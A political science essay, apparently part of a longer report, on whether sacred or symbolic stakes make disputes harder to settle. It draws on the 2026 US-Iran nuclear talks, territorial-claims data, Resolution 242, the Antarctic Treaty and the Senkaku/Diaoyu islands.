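The $300 billion was more than seven times what the psychologists had offered in their surveys, and Iran's government did not treat it as an insult or try to hide it. China Daily's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026) reports that the state news agency published the terms, including the sum, before Iran's president signed. But the memorandum did not present the money as payment for giving up enrichment. Money for reconstruction after a war could pass for compensation, which the Hamas leader Abu Marzouk also seemed to find easier to accept than payment for giving up a right. Diluting the stockpile is a clearer case of a trade, because Iran agreed to link it to the end of sanctions.

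The first breakdown was over shipping lanes, not enrichment. Xinhua's *As 60-day deadline for peace deal expires, U.S., Iran further apart* (2026) traces it to vague wording about shipping in the strait. Iran wanted commercial ships to use a lane on its own side, while the United States backed one off Oman. Washington said Iran attacked ships in the lane off Oman, and American forces bombed Iran for more than ten days in a row. At one point both sides declared the memorandum void. The dispute left little room to discuss anything else before the deadline for a final agreement passed on 17 August.

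In late September, Taegan Goddard's *Iran Pressed to Make Nuclear Concessions* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that mediators were urging Iran to offer concessions on its nuclear program after President Trump rejected its truce proposal, though they called this a long shot. In November, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that Iran would not send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. A Foreign Ministry spokesman added that Iran did not intend to suspend or reduce enrichment to get a deal, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026).

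Iran sent most of its uranium abroad under the 2015 deal, so although these statements sound absolute, any principle of keeping it at home is recent. Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called keeping the uranium in Iran a red line but said in the same interview that "a fair solution" was possible.

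The American position changed within days. On 9 November, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) described Trump's clearest sign yet that diplomacy could prevent another major round of fighting. Three days later, Trump said that the United States did not need a deal (*Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, Arms Control Association, 2026). He repeated this on 1 December and said that Iran had not "lived up to what they were supposed to be doing" (*Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran*, Xinhua, 2026). Araghchi replied in early December that Iran was still willing to talk but did not trust the United States. To restore trust, he said, Washington could either meet seven Iranian demands or take steps to build confidence so that the two sides could discuss them (*Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, Xinhua, 2026).

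### Other reasons to refuse

Iran has paid far more for its nuclear program than the electricity could be worth. Officially the program cost $7 billion, and other estimates go as high as $100 billion. Both figures predate the wars of 2025 and 2026. This spending doesn't by itself show that the program is sacred, because a government that values enrichment as protection against attack could also accept very large losses to keep it.

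Zimmt's account supports this second explanation. Khamenei saw the ability to build a bomb quickly as insurance for the regime, because it would deter attack without the risks of building a weapon. On the eve of the June 2025 war, Iran could have enriched its stockpile to weapons grade within two weeks, but he did not give the order, probably because he feared a war with Israel and the United States. Khamenei also drew a lesson from Libya, whose leader Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear program in 2003 and fell in 2011 to rebels with Western support. The conservative Iranian press made a similar argument about Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in 1994.

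The strikes strengthened the argument for a bomb among some Iranians and weakened it among others. In September 2025, 71 members of parliament called for nuclear weapons. Other Iranians replied that weapons had not protected Israel or Pakistan from attack, that a secret program would probably be discovered, and that a few untested bombs would deter nobody. After Iran closed the strait in 2026, Mohsen Rezaei, now head of the security council, said that the strait mattered more than "dozens of atomic bombs". An Iranian news agency published an article concluding that the country's real deterrent was the strait rather than nuclear energy.

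According to Tetlock's theory, comparing a sacred thing with a substitute should cause outrage. Iranian officials and commentators make such comparisons in public, and Therme and colleagues write that Iranians have debated the program mainly in terms of its cost since the 1970s. A committed minority may still hold the program sacred, and because of censorship, published debate may not reflect what Iranians think. But such public debate would be unlikely if most of the political elite considered these comparisons taboo.

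The clearest religious rule in the dispute forbids nuclear weapons. Khamenei declared them contrary to Islamic law, and officials cited his ruling for years as proof that Iran would never build one. Since the attacks, at least one member of parliament has suggested that there might be a way around the religious obstacle. If Iran's leaders drop the ban because they feel less safe, it would be another example of Tetlock's point that people call some values absolute only until the stakes rise.

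Mistrust can produce the same refusal as a sacred value. Suppose Iran's leaders consider enrichment worth $100 billion and the United States offers them $300 billion to end it. If they see only a one-in-four chance that the money will arrive, the offer is worth $75 billion to them and they refuse. If the chance rises to one in two, the offer is worth $150 billion and they accept. People who hold enrichment sacred would refuse in both cases. Unlike them, mistrustful leaders have a reason to ask for guarantees, as Araghchi has been doing. He told an Iranian newspaper in November that Iran wanted an agreement that would ensure "there was no further war".

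Iran's leaders have grounds for their mistrust. The United States left the 2015 deal three years after making it, and Israel attacked in June 2025 while Iran and the United States were still negotiating. Khamenei believed the nuclear issue was a pretext and Washington's aim was to overthrow the regime. In 2014 his website published a drawing of nine matchsticks, each standing for a complaint the West could raise next. Therme and colleagues partly agree, since they think some American hawks would oppose any agreement that left the Islamic Republic in power.

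A guaranteed payment would not fully solve this problem, because Iran would be weaker without enrichment and less able to resist any new demands. Finland had the same worry about giving Stalin the islands near Leningrad. This is a commitment problem, and the United States has one too. Critics of the 2015 deal expected Iran to wait for the limits to expire and then build a bomb. Since June 2025 Iran has also kept inspectors out of the sites that were bombed. In November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where it believes Iran stores its most enriched uranium. A government that cannot check what happens to the uranium has a reason to demand zero enrichment, even if it would accept a small, well-monitored program.

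Washington has therefore made all-or-nothing demands in these talks at least as much as Tehran has, and security concerns can explain much of the resistance on both sides. Sacred values may still limit what Iran can concede. In 2010 these values were most common among supporters of the regime, and the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's ideological military force, now have a large role in the country's leadership. A leader who renounced enrichment altogether might lose supporters whom no economic benefit could win back.

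An offer that recognised Iran's right to enrich but suspended all enrichment for a decade would help to distinguish attachment to a principle from a desire for deterrence. People who care mainly about the principle might accept it, just as the absolutists in the 2007 experiments softened when the other side made a symbolic concession. A government that wants centrifuges for deterrence would see little value in the recognition and still object to the suspension.

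## Does symbolically valued territory produce more wars and longer ones?

The dispute with Iran is a single case, so it cannot show whether symbolic stakes make war more likely in general. Territorial disputes allow a broader test, because states have had hundreds of them over land ranging from holy cities to uninhabited islands. Political scientists say that land has intangible salience when it matters for identity, history or religion, and tangible salience when it matters for resources, population or strategy. If symbolic attachment makes bargaining fail, states should fight more often over land with high intangible salience. Their wars over it might also be deadlier, longer or more likely to recur, but each of these claims needs separate evidence.

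### How researchers score a territory

Most of this research uses data from the Issue Correlates of War project (ICOW). *The Issue Correlates of War Territorial Claims Data, 1816-2001* (Frederick, Hensel and Macaulay 2017) describes the project's complete list of 843 territorial claims worldwide. The project records a claim only when official government representatives demand sovereignty over a specific piece of land that another state holds. This excludes vague demands for living space and campaigns by private citizens. The list includes claims made without any threat of force, which is essential because researchers could not use armed confrontations alone to explain why some disputes stay peaceful.

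The researchers then looked for militarized disputes over each claim. A militarized dispute is a threat, display or use of force between states, ranging from an ultimatum to a world war. They counted only attempts to change who held the claimed land, since rivals over territory also clash about other things. According to *Getting to the Root of the Issue(s)* (2022), 38 percent of the militarized disputes between pairs of states from 1900 to 2010 included events connected to armed conflict inside a country. By ICOW's count, 42 percent of territorial claims led to at least one militarized dispute, and 28 percent led to at least one with deaths.

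The researchers score intangible salience from 0 to 6. They give each of the two states one point if it regards the land as part of its homeland and not as a colony, one if it has a religious, ethnic, linguistic or similar tie to the land or the people there, and one if it has governed the land within the past two centuries. Questions about resources, strategic location and population give a tangible score with the same range.

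Suppose state A lost a province to state B eighty years ago, and many people there still speak A's language. If A also considers the province part of its homeland, A contributes three points. B contributes one point for governing the province and another if it too sees the province as homeland, which would bring the total to 5 out of 6.

A claim can score high even if no one holds the land sacred. In 97 percent of claims, the state that holds the land gets the point for having governed it. The challenger, which wants the land, regards it as homeland in 77 percent of claims, and the holder does in 67 percent. Identity ties are much rarer, at 35 percent for challengers and 37 percent for holders, and supply only about a fifth of the average score of about 3.5. A challenger gets no more identity points for a holy city than for a valley where some villagers share its language.

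The score also doesn't measure whether people would accept money for the land or agree to partition it. Research that uses the score can therefore test whether history and identity make disputes over land more dangerous, but it tests theories about indivisible stakes and sacred values only indirectly.

### More force and more agreements

Hensel and Mitchell's *Issue indivisibility and territorial claims* (2005) examined 191 claims in the Americas and Western Europe from 1816 to 2001, counting each pair of rival states separately. Militarized disputes and wars were both significantly more likely over land with high intangible salience, as Hensel and Mitchell expected. They also expected fewer settlements over such land, but states were much more likely to reach peaceful agreements over it.

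That second result is hard to reconcile with the theory of indivisible issues. If symbolic land could not be shared or exchanged, agreements over it should be rare.

One explanation is that governments put more effort of every kind into disputes they care about. In *Bones of Contention*, Hensel, Mitchell and colleagues (2008) found this pattern in a larger set of 416 claims to land, rivers and maritime zones. For land, they used a twelve-point score that mixed symbolic and material value, and they estimated that the chance of a militarized dispute in a given year rose from about 1 percent for the least valuable stakes to about 5 percent for the most valuable. If those risks stayed constant for twenty years, the chance of at least one militarized dispute would be 18 percent for the least valuable stakes and 64 percent for the most valuable.

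The chance of a peaceful attempt to manage the dispute also more than doubled between the least and most valuable stakes. Peaceful attempts were common throughout, with 1,004 over land compared with 205 militarized ones. Hensel and colleagues reason that leaders will accept the losses that come with force only when a great deal is at stake, and even then would rather get what they want without them. Other governments also have more reason to push for talks when a dispute could threaten their region.

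More talks can lead to more agreements even if each round is less likely to succeed. Suppose two states hold talks over a trivial island in 10 years out of 100 and half succeed, giving 5 agreements. If they hold talks over a treasured province in 24 years out of 100 and a third succeed, they reach 8 agreements.

An agreement also may not settle who owns the land. ICOW counts talks about a small part of the territory, about how people may use it, and about procedures such as sending the case to arbitration. Two governments could reach several such agreements while each still claimed the whole territory. A count of agreements is therefore weak evidence that either side gave up something it considered sacred.

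Another possibility is that symbolic claims are easier to satisfy because they have limits. In their review of this research, *Homelands and Nationalism*, Shelef and Koo (2021) note that a nationalist who demands the homeland normally demands only the homeland. This makes a promise to ask for nothing more easier to believe, so symbolic value could ease a commitment problem while making the land itself harder to give up.

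People who reject every compromise may still favour a peaceful procedure, as most of the strictest respondents in the Japanese survey did. *Belief in Territorial Indivisibility and Public Preferences for Dispute Resolution* uses this finding to explain why states with no realistic military option sometimes turn to arbitration without softening their claims.

### Are the disputes deadlier?

The global ICOW data show a clear link between the value of land and deadly conflict. The table groups claims by their combined symbolic and material score.

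| Combined score | Claims | Led to a militarized dispute | Led to one with deaths | Share of militarized claims with deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (8–12) | 402 | 53% | 40% | 74% |
| Moderate (5–7) | 356 | 35% | 19% | 54% |
| Low (1–4) | 85 | 18% | 7% | 40% |

States were more likely to use or threaten force over valuable land, and when they did, people were more likely to die. The last figure for low-scoring claims is rough, because only 15 became militarized. The score also combines features such as shrines and oil fields, so it cannot show which were responsible.

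As Shelef and Koo summarise it, Hensel and Mitchell's study found that material value mattered for low-level militarized disputes, while symbolic value had a stronger effect on fatal disputes and full-scale wars. This is the best evidence that symbolic value makes disputes more severe, although it comes from only two regions. It also concerns whether disputes became fatal or escalated to war, not how many people died in them.

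The history of new territorial claims fits this pattern less well. Frederick and colleagues report average scores for the claims that began in each era and the share that eventually led to deaths.

| Era when the claim began | Average intangible score | Average tangible score | Led to deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1899 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 23% |
| 1900–1945 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 33% |
| 1946–1989 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 27% |
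| 1990–2001 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 13% |

New claims became steadily more symbolic, partly because decolonization left more pairs of states that both saw the disputed land as homeland. Deadly conflict did not increase along with symbolic value. It was most common among claims that began between 1900 and 1945, when the average material value of claims was also highest. The last row covers only 45 claims, each observed for at most twelve years, and much else changed between these eras. Still, other changes have outweighed any danger that symbolic value adds.

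### Lost homelands

Shelef and Koo criticise measures like ICOW's for treating a homeland as nearly permanent. Once a state has governed a place, it counts as part of that state's homeland for two centuries, however people's views of it change. But few German nationalists still claim the land east of the Oder and Neisse rivers, and Italian nationalists no longer include the Croatian and Slovenian parts of Istria in their homeland.

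In studies published in 2016 and 2020, Shelef instead recorded whether people still described land that a new border had separated from their country as part of the homeland. International conflict was more common over lost land that they described this way, and it declined after they stopped.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of different territories, because it follows the same land over time. A province keeps its minerals and mountain passes when politicians drop it from their maps, so a change in its material value is unlikely to explain the decline in conflict. But a government may stop calling land its homeland because it has lost hope of recovering it, or because it wants better relations with the neighbour. Either could reduce conflict even if the new wording had no effect.

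The German case shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. West Germany's Christian Democrats had argued for reunion with the Saar and East Germany on the basis of international law and self-determination. Once Poland became a democracy, the same principles made it harder for them to claim the land east of the Oder and Neisse. Their arguments therefore helped end the claim. But West Germany also needed the wartime Allies' consent to reunify, which gave it a practical reason to accept the border.

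According to Shelef and Koo, Kelle (2017) found that ethnic groups were more likely to seek independence for land with symbolic value. Kelle's measure includes cultural heritage and sacred sites. The finding concerns demands for independence in civil conflict, so it fits Toft's argument about Chechnya better than it fits a dispute between two governments that each already have a state.

### What religious governments fight for

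If sacred values drive wars between states, governments that claim to defend a faith should be especially willing to fight for symbolic land. *Defending the Faith* (Zellman and Fox 2020) tests this on territorial claims from 1990 to 2001. Zellman and Fox called a state religiously exclusive if it supported and largely controlled an official religion and was among the quarter of states that discriminated most against minority faiths. They expected such states to use force mainly over land to which they had identity ties.

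The results showed the opposite. Religiously exclusive challengers militarized disputes more often than other states, but over land with strategic or economic value. Identity ties made them no more likely to use force than secular states. The link between the land's material value and militarized disputes was roughly ten times as strong for these challengers as for states that discriminated heavily without controlling an official religion.

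The result rests on few events. The data contain 1,414 observations, each covering one claim between two states in one year. Only 101 include a militarized dispute, and these come from just 39 separate disputes, because several states can take part in the same one. Nine religiously exclusive challengers account for 103 observations. At the average rate, about seven of those would include a militarized dispute, and even a rate several times higher would leave a small sample.

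The measure of identity is also broad. For example, a religious government may care little about people across the border who speak its language but practise another faith. Every territory to which the state that held it had an identity tie also had material value, so the researchers could not fully separate identity from material value.

Zellman and Fox speculate that leaders who have proved their devotion at home are freer to compromise abroad. They point to the Gulf monarchies' growing cooperation with Israel, which meant less support for the Palestinians. Armenia, which privileges its national church, has likewise kept cordial relations with Georgia and refused to back Armenians there who want autonomy. It has also stayed quiet about Georgian clergy taking over historic Armenian churches.

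More detailed data on religious stakes in disputes from 1990 to 2010 support part of this idea. The data cover two kinds of stake: contested sacred sites, which matter to a wide public, and communities of fellow believers across a border, which matter mainly to religious voters. Religious governments dealt more peacefully with claims over sacred sites, probably because rivals at home could not easily accuse them of betraying the faith. But they were prone to conflict over fellow believers because they depended on religious voters. Secular governments avoided escalation over fellow believers but struggled to contain disputes over sacred sites.

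Peaceful settlement after the Cold War followed a similar division. Strongly religious governments negotiated directly over religious issues with wide appeal, but avoided legally binding procedures over issues that mattered mainly to religious voters. Moderately religious governments tended to avoid both. The religious importance of the land did not affect how secular governments sought a settlement.

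A sacred site is about the best candidate for an indivisible stake, so this is evidence against the view that such places make war likely regardless of who governs. It also fits Hassner's emphasis on religious authorities. The risk of war seems to depend on whether a leader can make a concession without losing the believers' trust.

### Longer wars and repeated ones

The bargaining model suggests that wars over symbolically valued territory should last longer. A state that values territory more will fight for it even when its chance of winning is lower, so it should also take longer to give up when a war goes badly. But this reasoning applies equally to territory valued for its oil.

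There is very little evidence that wars over symbolically valued territory last longer. Hensel and Mitchell, Shelef, and Zellman and Fox all studied whether conflict occurs, not how long it lasts. No study seems to have tested this for wars between states. The claim may be true, but for now it rests on theory and famous examples.

Researchers know somewhat more about how long territorial claims last than about how long wars over territory last. Wiegand (2011), in *Enduring Territorial Disputes*, counted 71 unresolved disputes involving nearly 40 percent of all sovereign states. She argues that some governments deliberately keep a dispute alive as leverage in negotiations over something else, so a claim can last for generations without the government caring much about the land. A long dispute is therefore poor evidence that the land is sacred, and even weaker evidence of how long a war over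 it would last.

Researchers could use the ICOW data to test whether claims with high intangible scores last longer than claims with low scores, and whether they end differently. By 2001, 736 of the 843 claims had ended and 107 were still open. Bilateral talks had ended 29 percent of the 736, and military victory had ended 25 percent, counting treaties that only confirmed the result of a war as victories. Challengers had dropped or renounced another 15 percent. Frederick and colleagues did not divide these outcomes by symbolic value.

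The evidence on recurrence is better, but it is mostly about conflict in general. Hensel and colleagues estimated that one militarized dispute in the previous year raised the chance of another from 2.1 to 5.0 percent. At the top of their scale, after many recent disputes, the chance was 75 percent. These estimates control for the value of what is at stake, so they show that conflict tends to lead to more conflict whatever the dispute is about. Symbolic value could still contribute indirectly by making an initial clash more likely.

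Recent fighting also raised the yearly chance of a peaceful attempt at settlement, from 11.0 to 14.5 percent. Failed talks were followed by more talks and somewhat more force. Surprisingly, successful talks did not significantly reduce later militarized disputes. The same two states can therefore alternate between fighting and negotiating for decades, which is another possible reason Hensel and Mitchell found both more wars and more agreements over the same kind of land.

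### Which came first, the symbol or the dispute?

If wars make land symbolic, symbolic land and war would be associated even if symbolic value caused no wars. Under ICOW's scoring, wars do this partly by definition, because a claim earns a point when a state wants back land it recently governed. France met that condition after Germany took Alsace-Lorraine in 1871. The war had raised the symbolic score, so a later war over the same land would seem to support the theory even if its real cause was the original defeat. Among 209 claims in Asia and Oceania between 1816 and 2001, those that grew out of an incursion, a loss of territory or national independence were significantly more likely to escalate than claims without such origins.

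Hassner argues that attachment to a territory hardens as a dispute ages, and research that Shelef and Koo review finds that territorial conflict affects how people identify with their nation. An identity tie that researchers record fifty years into a dispute may therefore have been much weaker at the start.

Leaders may also give territory symbolic value themselves. Wiegand writes that they "can easily embed symbolic value onto claimed territory", and Henripin's indivisibility claims are a deliberate version of this. If a government wants a harbour for its navy and then fills schoolbooks with stories about the harbour's heroic past, the harbour's naval value could be the real cause of a war that seems to be about history. Zellman and Fox doubt that leaders have this much freedom, because such stories persuade few people who did not already know them. If they are right, a government would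 find it easier to exploit an old attachment than to create a new one.

A shift in power could cause both the symbolism and the war. If the shift makes compromise feel like a loss to both states, as Braniff argues, each would have reason to appeal to history, but they might fight over the shift even without those appeals.

Scoring disputes in hindsight can also exaggerate the link between symbolic value and war. Scholars score old disputes from surviving records, and a dispute that led to war leaves far more speeches and histories to search for signs of attachment than one that faded away. ICOW's summary of each claim also uses the highest score it ever reached, and a long claim has more time both to reach a high score and to become militarized. With a constant risk of 2 percent a year, a claim that lasts ten years has an 18 percent chance of at least one militarized dispute, and one that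 lasts sixty years has a 70 percent chance. Comparing claims year by year, as Hensel and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem.

These problems would mostly exaggerate the effect of symbols, but states' choice of which land to claim could make that effect look smaller than it is. Lee's *Resources and Territorial Claims* (2024) found that in South America between 1830 and 2001, states were less likely to claim land with oil or minerals. If governments claim such land only when they are unusually determined to have it, the resource-rich territories in the data will be those they were most willing to fight for. Material value would then seem more dangerous than it is, and studies such as Zellman and Fox's would understate the relative importance of symbols.

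## Can a dispute be managed without dividing the stake?

Governments that cannot divide a stake or pay each other for it can still agree on how to manage the dispute. They can sign an agreement that each side can interpret in its own favour, set their claims aside, give different states different powers over the same place, or hand the decision to a court. Only a court ruling obliges a government to give up its claim. With the other methods, leaders can tell their supporters that they have conceded nothing, which matters most when people hold the stake sacred.

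### Wording that each side reads in its own favour

Diplomats call deliberately vague wording constructive ambiguity, and the standard example is UN Security Council *Resolution 242* (1967). In June 1967 Israel captured Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank, the Old City of Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. The resolution, adopted that November, called for "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict" and an end to all states of war. It also affirmed every state's right to live within "secure and recognized boundaries". It did not specify which territories Israel had to leave, by when, or where the boundaries would run.

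The UN Security Council's *1382nd Meeting* (1967), the official record of the debate, shows that governments voted for the same text while interpreting it in contradictory ways. India's representative said before the vote that the text required withdrawal from "all the territories". Lord Caradon, the British diplomat who sponsored it, answered that each delegation could have its own interpretation but only the resolution would bind them. All 15 members then voted in favour. Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, afterwards told the Indian representative that the negotiators had discussed such additions at length and deliberately left them out. France relied on the French version, which is equally authentic and refers to withdrawal "des territoires occupés". Naharnet's *The Tricky UN Resolution on Middle East Peace* explains that "des" here means "of the", which would cover all the occupied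 land.

The governments had agreed that withdrawal and recognition belonged together and that a UN envoy should help the parties negotiate, but had left open how much land Israel would return. A government that rejected the text would have lost a document it could quote in support of its own claim, but Syria rejected it anyway. Its representative complained that the text set no time limit for withdrawal, and quoted a news report that Israel "could live" with it.

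The disputed city from the earlier examples shows both the appeal and the danger of such a text. War was worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. Suppose the two sign a text that leaves the city's final ownership open, and each is 70 percent sure that its own reading will prevail. The text is then worth 0.7 to each, and both prefer it to war. Overconfidence about wording makes a deal easier to sign, unlike overconfidence about armies, which can prevent one. But the two estimates cannot both be right. If A's reading prevails, B gets nothing and would rather fight.

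Critics of ambiguity can therefore argue that it only postpones conflict, and the history of Resolution 242 partly supports them. Lynk's *Conceived in Law* describes a debate, still going on forty years later, over whether the resolution requires Israel to leave all the land, allows minor changes to the old lines, or lets Israel keep some of its conquests. An essay published by JCFA, an Israeli research institute, argues that the text does not require a full withdrawal. Meanwhile, Israel held the land. On the day of the vote, Syria's representative read out a New York Times report that Israelis had already founded four settlements in the occupied territories.

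A clear version of Resolution 242 was not a real option in 1967. India, Mali and Nigeria had proposed a more explicit draft, but Nigeria's representative admitted that it lacked the parties' consent. The United States dropped an amendment on the arms race because it feared that any change would upset the balance of the vaguer text. Egypt and Syria went to war with Israel again in 1973, but they wanted their land back and would have wanted it whatever the resolution said. In 1979 Israel agreed to return all of Sinai to Egypt in a peace treaty that followed from talks based on the resolution. The vague text was useful once Egypt and Israel wanted a settlement, but it did little to make the other governments want one.

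In Northern Ireland, the Good Friday Agreement combined vague wording with a clear procedure. The region stays in the United Kingdom unless a majority of its people vote to join the Irish Republic. Unionists could read this as securing the Union, and nationalists could read it as a way to leave. The terms on weapons were much vaguer. The parties promised to use any influence they had to bring about paramilitary disarmament within two years, and they soon disagreed about whether republicans could join the government before the Irish Republican Army (IRA) had disarmed. That quarrel helped bring down the power-sharing government more than once before the IRA finished disarming in 2005. The conflict caused by the vague clause stayed mostly political, perhaps because everyone already knew how voters could settle which state the region belonged to.

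### Claims frozen by treaty

Shelving means setting a sovereignty claim aside without renouncing it. But waiting can weaken a state's position, because governing a place usually strengthens a legal claim to it. Suppose two states, A and B, can each build a base on disputed land, and a base costs $10 million a year and takes a legal advantage worth $30 million from the rival. If only A builds one, A gains $20 million and B loses $30 million. If both build, the advantages cancel out and each wastes $10 million. Neither can safely stop first, because it would then lose $30 million instead of $10 million.

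A race of this kind seemed likely in Antarctica in the 1950s. Seven states claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but kept the right to make them. According to a page from the Antarctic Treaty's secretariat, reproduced by Nation Dates NZ (2020), the United States and Russia still maintain a "basis of claim".

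Twelve governments signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961) in December 1959. Article IV lets each party keep its claim without requiring the others to recognise it. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support a claim, weaken one or create a new one. In the example, the value of the legal advantage from a base falls from $30 million to zero, so a government will build one only if the research is worth the $10 million cost.

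Shelving a dispute favours whichever side controls the territory if possession strengthens that side's claim. Article IV prevents possession from having that effect for as long as the treaty lasts.

The rest of the treaty makes the freeze easier to trust. It bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. Any party with a vote can send observers into any station at any time, without permission from the government that runs it. The treaty has no simple right of exit, and leaving is slow. Since 1991 any voting party has been able to call a review conference. If an amendment approved there has not entered into force within two years, a party may give notice to leave, which takes effect two years later. A government that planned to grab territory would give the others at least four years' warning.

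Argentina and Britain provide a rough comparison. In 1982 they fought a war over the Falkland Islands, which lie north of the Antarctic Treaty's boundary at 60 degrees south, but they did not fight over the Antarctic land that both claim. The treaty is probably not the only reason. The Falklands had a settled British population, whereas Antarctica has no permanent inhabitants or holy sites, so leaders risked much less by not pressing their claims there.

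The freeze has held up to 2026, but it does not settle how states may use the region. Article VI leaves rights on the high seas untouched, so governments manage fishing under a separate convention. Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, reports that the commission that runs it failed for the tenth year in a row to agree on a new marine reserve. Its members also left their October meeting without revised fishing rules, although pressure to expand the catch was growing, according to Heilprin (2026), in *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*. The minutes of that year's treaty meeting, however, came out in record time after Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea pushed for more openness, according to Walters (2026), in *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*.

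### An unwritten understanding in the East China Sea

The Senkaku islands, which China calls the Diaoyu, are eight uninhabited islets with a combined area of about five square kilometres. Japan made them part of Okinawa in 1895 and administers them now. A survey in 1968 suggested there might be oil nearby, and in 1971 China and Taiwan formally claimed the islands. China says they have belonged to it for centuries.

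Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Senkaku Islands* (2013) quotes the conversations that China treats as an agreement to shelve the dispute. In September 1972, while the two countries were establishing diplomatic relations, Japan's prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, asked Premier Zhou Enlai about the islands. Zhou said he did not want to discuss them. In October 1978, during peace treaty negotiations, Vice Premier Deng Xiaoping told Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda that the next generation would probably be wiser and find a solution. Fukuda did not respond. Deng then told reporters that both countries had promised to leave the matter aside, and added, "I don't mind if it's shelved for ten years."

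If this was an agreement, it gave China a treaty with its rich neighbour without requiring China to renounce its claim or Japan to give up the islands. Neither had an obvious reason to disturb it, since a quarrel over a few rocks would have endangered a valuable relationship. But the two governments wrote nothing down, and they now disagree about whether there was an agreement. An article in China Daily (2012) argues from the records that the leaders did reach an understanding. The Japanese ministry replies that Deng spoke only for himself. It also points out that Tanaka made the remark some people cite as his consent a day before Zhou mentioned the islands, in a discussion of other subjects. The ministry says that Japan made its position clear at the time, although the exchanges it quotes contain no objection to what Deng told the press.

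Japan says that no dispute over the islands exists, so it has a reason to deny the understanding to shelve one, even if its leaders once found that understanding convenient. Silence served Japan better than a signed text would have, because it could go on governing the islands while China waited. In the same document, the ministry argues that title depends on the "continuous and peaceful display of sovereignty". By that standard, every quiet year helped Japan, so the objection that shelving favours the side in control applies fully here.

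The arrangement nevertheless kept the peace for decades before it broke down. Reuters' *China coast guard patrolled Japan-held islands almost daily in 2025* (2026) describes the crisis of 2010, when Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with Japanese vessels. On 11 September 2012 Japan's government bought three of the islands from a private owner, largely to keep them away from the nationalist governor of Tokyo, who wanted to buy and develop them. Tokyo considered the purchase only a transfer of land under Japanese law, but Beijing saw it as a change in the status quo and sent patrol ships. With a written agreement, each government could at least have checked the purchase against a list of forbidden acts.

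In November 2014 the two governments tried again, this time in writing. According to *Senkaku Power Game*, they negotiated discreetly and released a statement three days before their leaders' first meeting in more than two years. The statement acknowledged that they had different views about how tension had arisen around the islands. China could read this as an admission that sovereignty was in dispute, while Japan could say it had admitted only a difference over the tension. The leaders met, but the statement did not stop the patrols.

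The Taipei Times (2025) reports that Chinese vessels sailed near the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands a record 355 times in 2024, and Reuters reports patrols on 357 days in 2025. In 2026 Japan's coast guard counted 74 consecutive days of patrols up to 21 October, when the run ended because of an approaching typhoon, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language service (2026). The patrols resemble the race to reinforce claims that Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty prevents in Antarctica, since China would weaken its claim by staying away and Japan would weaken its own by not responding to the ships.

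Both governments have also shown some restraint. Chinese ships enter the waters immediately around the islands about once a month. The Diplomat's *China Coast Guard Vessels Regularly Enter Territorial Waters* describes these intrusions as apparently ceremonial. Such a ceremony lets China restate its claim without trying to seize anything. After a confrontation in December 2025, Tokyo began encouraging fishermen to stay away from the islands.

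This restraint came under strain during 2026. The two countries were already in their worst diplomatic dispute for more than a decade, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that Japan might intervene if China attacked Taiwan. In July their coast guards faced off, and each claimed to have driven the other out (CNA's *Japan, China coast guards face off near disputed islands* (2026)). On 26 November China protested about another Japanese boat and told Japan to respect the 2014 statement (Xinhua's *China lodges protest with Japan over its vessels' illegal intrusion into waters* (2026)). Global Times' *CCG expels intruding Japanese boat from China's Diaoyu Dao territorial waters* (2026) reports that China said it had expelled a further boat on 5 and 6 December, and that the Chinese military had been flying combat readiness patrols over the East China Sea. Beijing thus still appealed to the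 2014 statement twelve years later, even as both sides accused each other of breaking the peace.

### Splitting the functions of sovereignty

Sovereignty over a place includes separate powers, such as policing it, taxing it, deciding who may enter and selling the resources under it. States can divide these powers even when neither will agree to divide the territory. In a condominium, two states hold sovereignty jointly. France and Spain share Pheasant Island, an uninhabited islet in the river between them, and take turns administering it for six months at a time, much as Fearon imagined rival kings taking turns on a throne.

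The Antarctic Treaty splits criminal and civil jurisdiction by nationality. If an Argentine scientist on an official exchange commits an offence at a British station on land that both countries claim, the two governments might both insist on holding the trial. Under Article VIII, inspectors, exchanged scientists and their staff answer only to the courts of their own country for what they do in the course of their work, so a trial can be held without settling whose land it is. Under Article IV, a government that arrested a foreign scientist would gain nothing for its claim, and it would expose its own scientists to the same treatment.

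The treaty settles jurisdiction only over the people whose movements the parties most needed to protect. It leaves open who has jurisdiction over everyone else, such as tourists, and requires governments to consult each other if a dispute arises.

China and Japan attempted something similar with gas. Their claims to the seabed of the East China Sea overlap, and in 2008 they agreed in principle to develop part of the area jointly without affecting either side's legal position. They still needed a treaty to carry this out, and China suspended the talks after the collision in 2010. In early 2026 China installed another drilling rig near the median line between the two coasts, according to *Statistical Data and Analysis (as of January 15)* (2026) from RIPS, a Japanese research institute.

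Governments have much more reason to share access to Antarctica than to share a gas field. Scientists gain from access to all of Antarctica, and a government that shut others out would lose some of that access. Gas is worth the same to whoever pumps it. If a field would yield $100 million, and China could extract $80 million of it alone or take half under a joint scheme, it would give up $30 million by sharing. Japan could make sharing worthwhile for China only by offering or threatening something worth more than $30 million.

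### Letting a court decide

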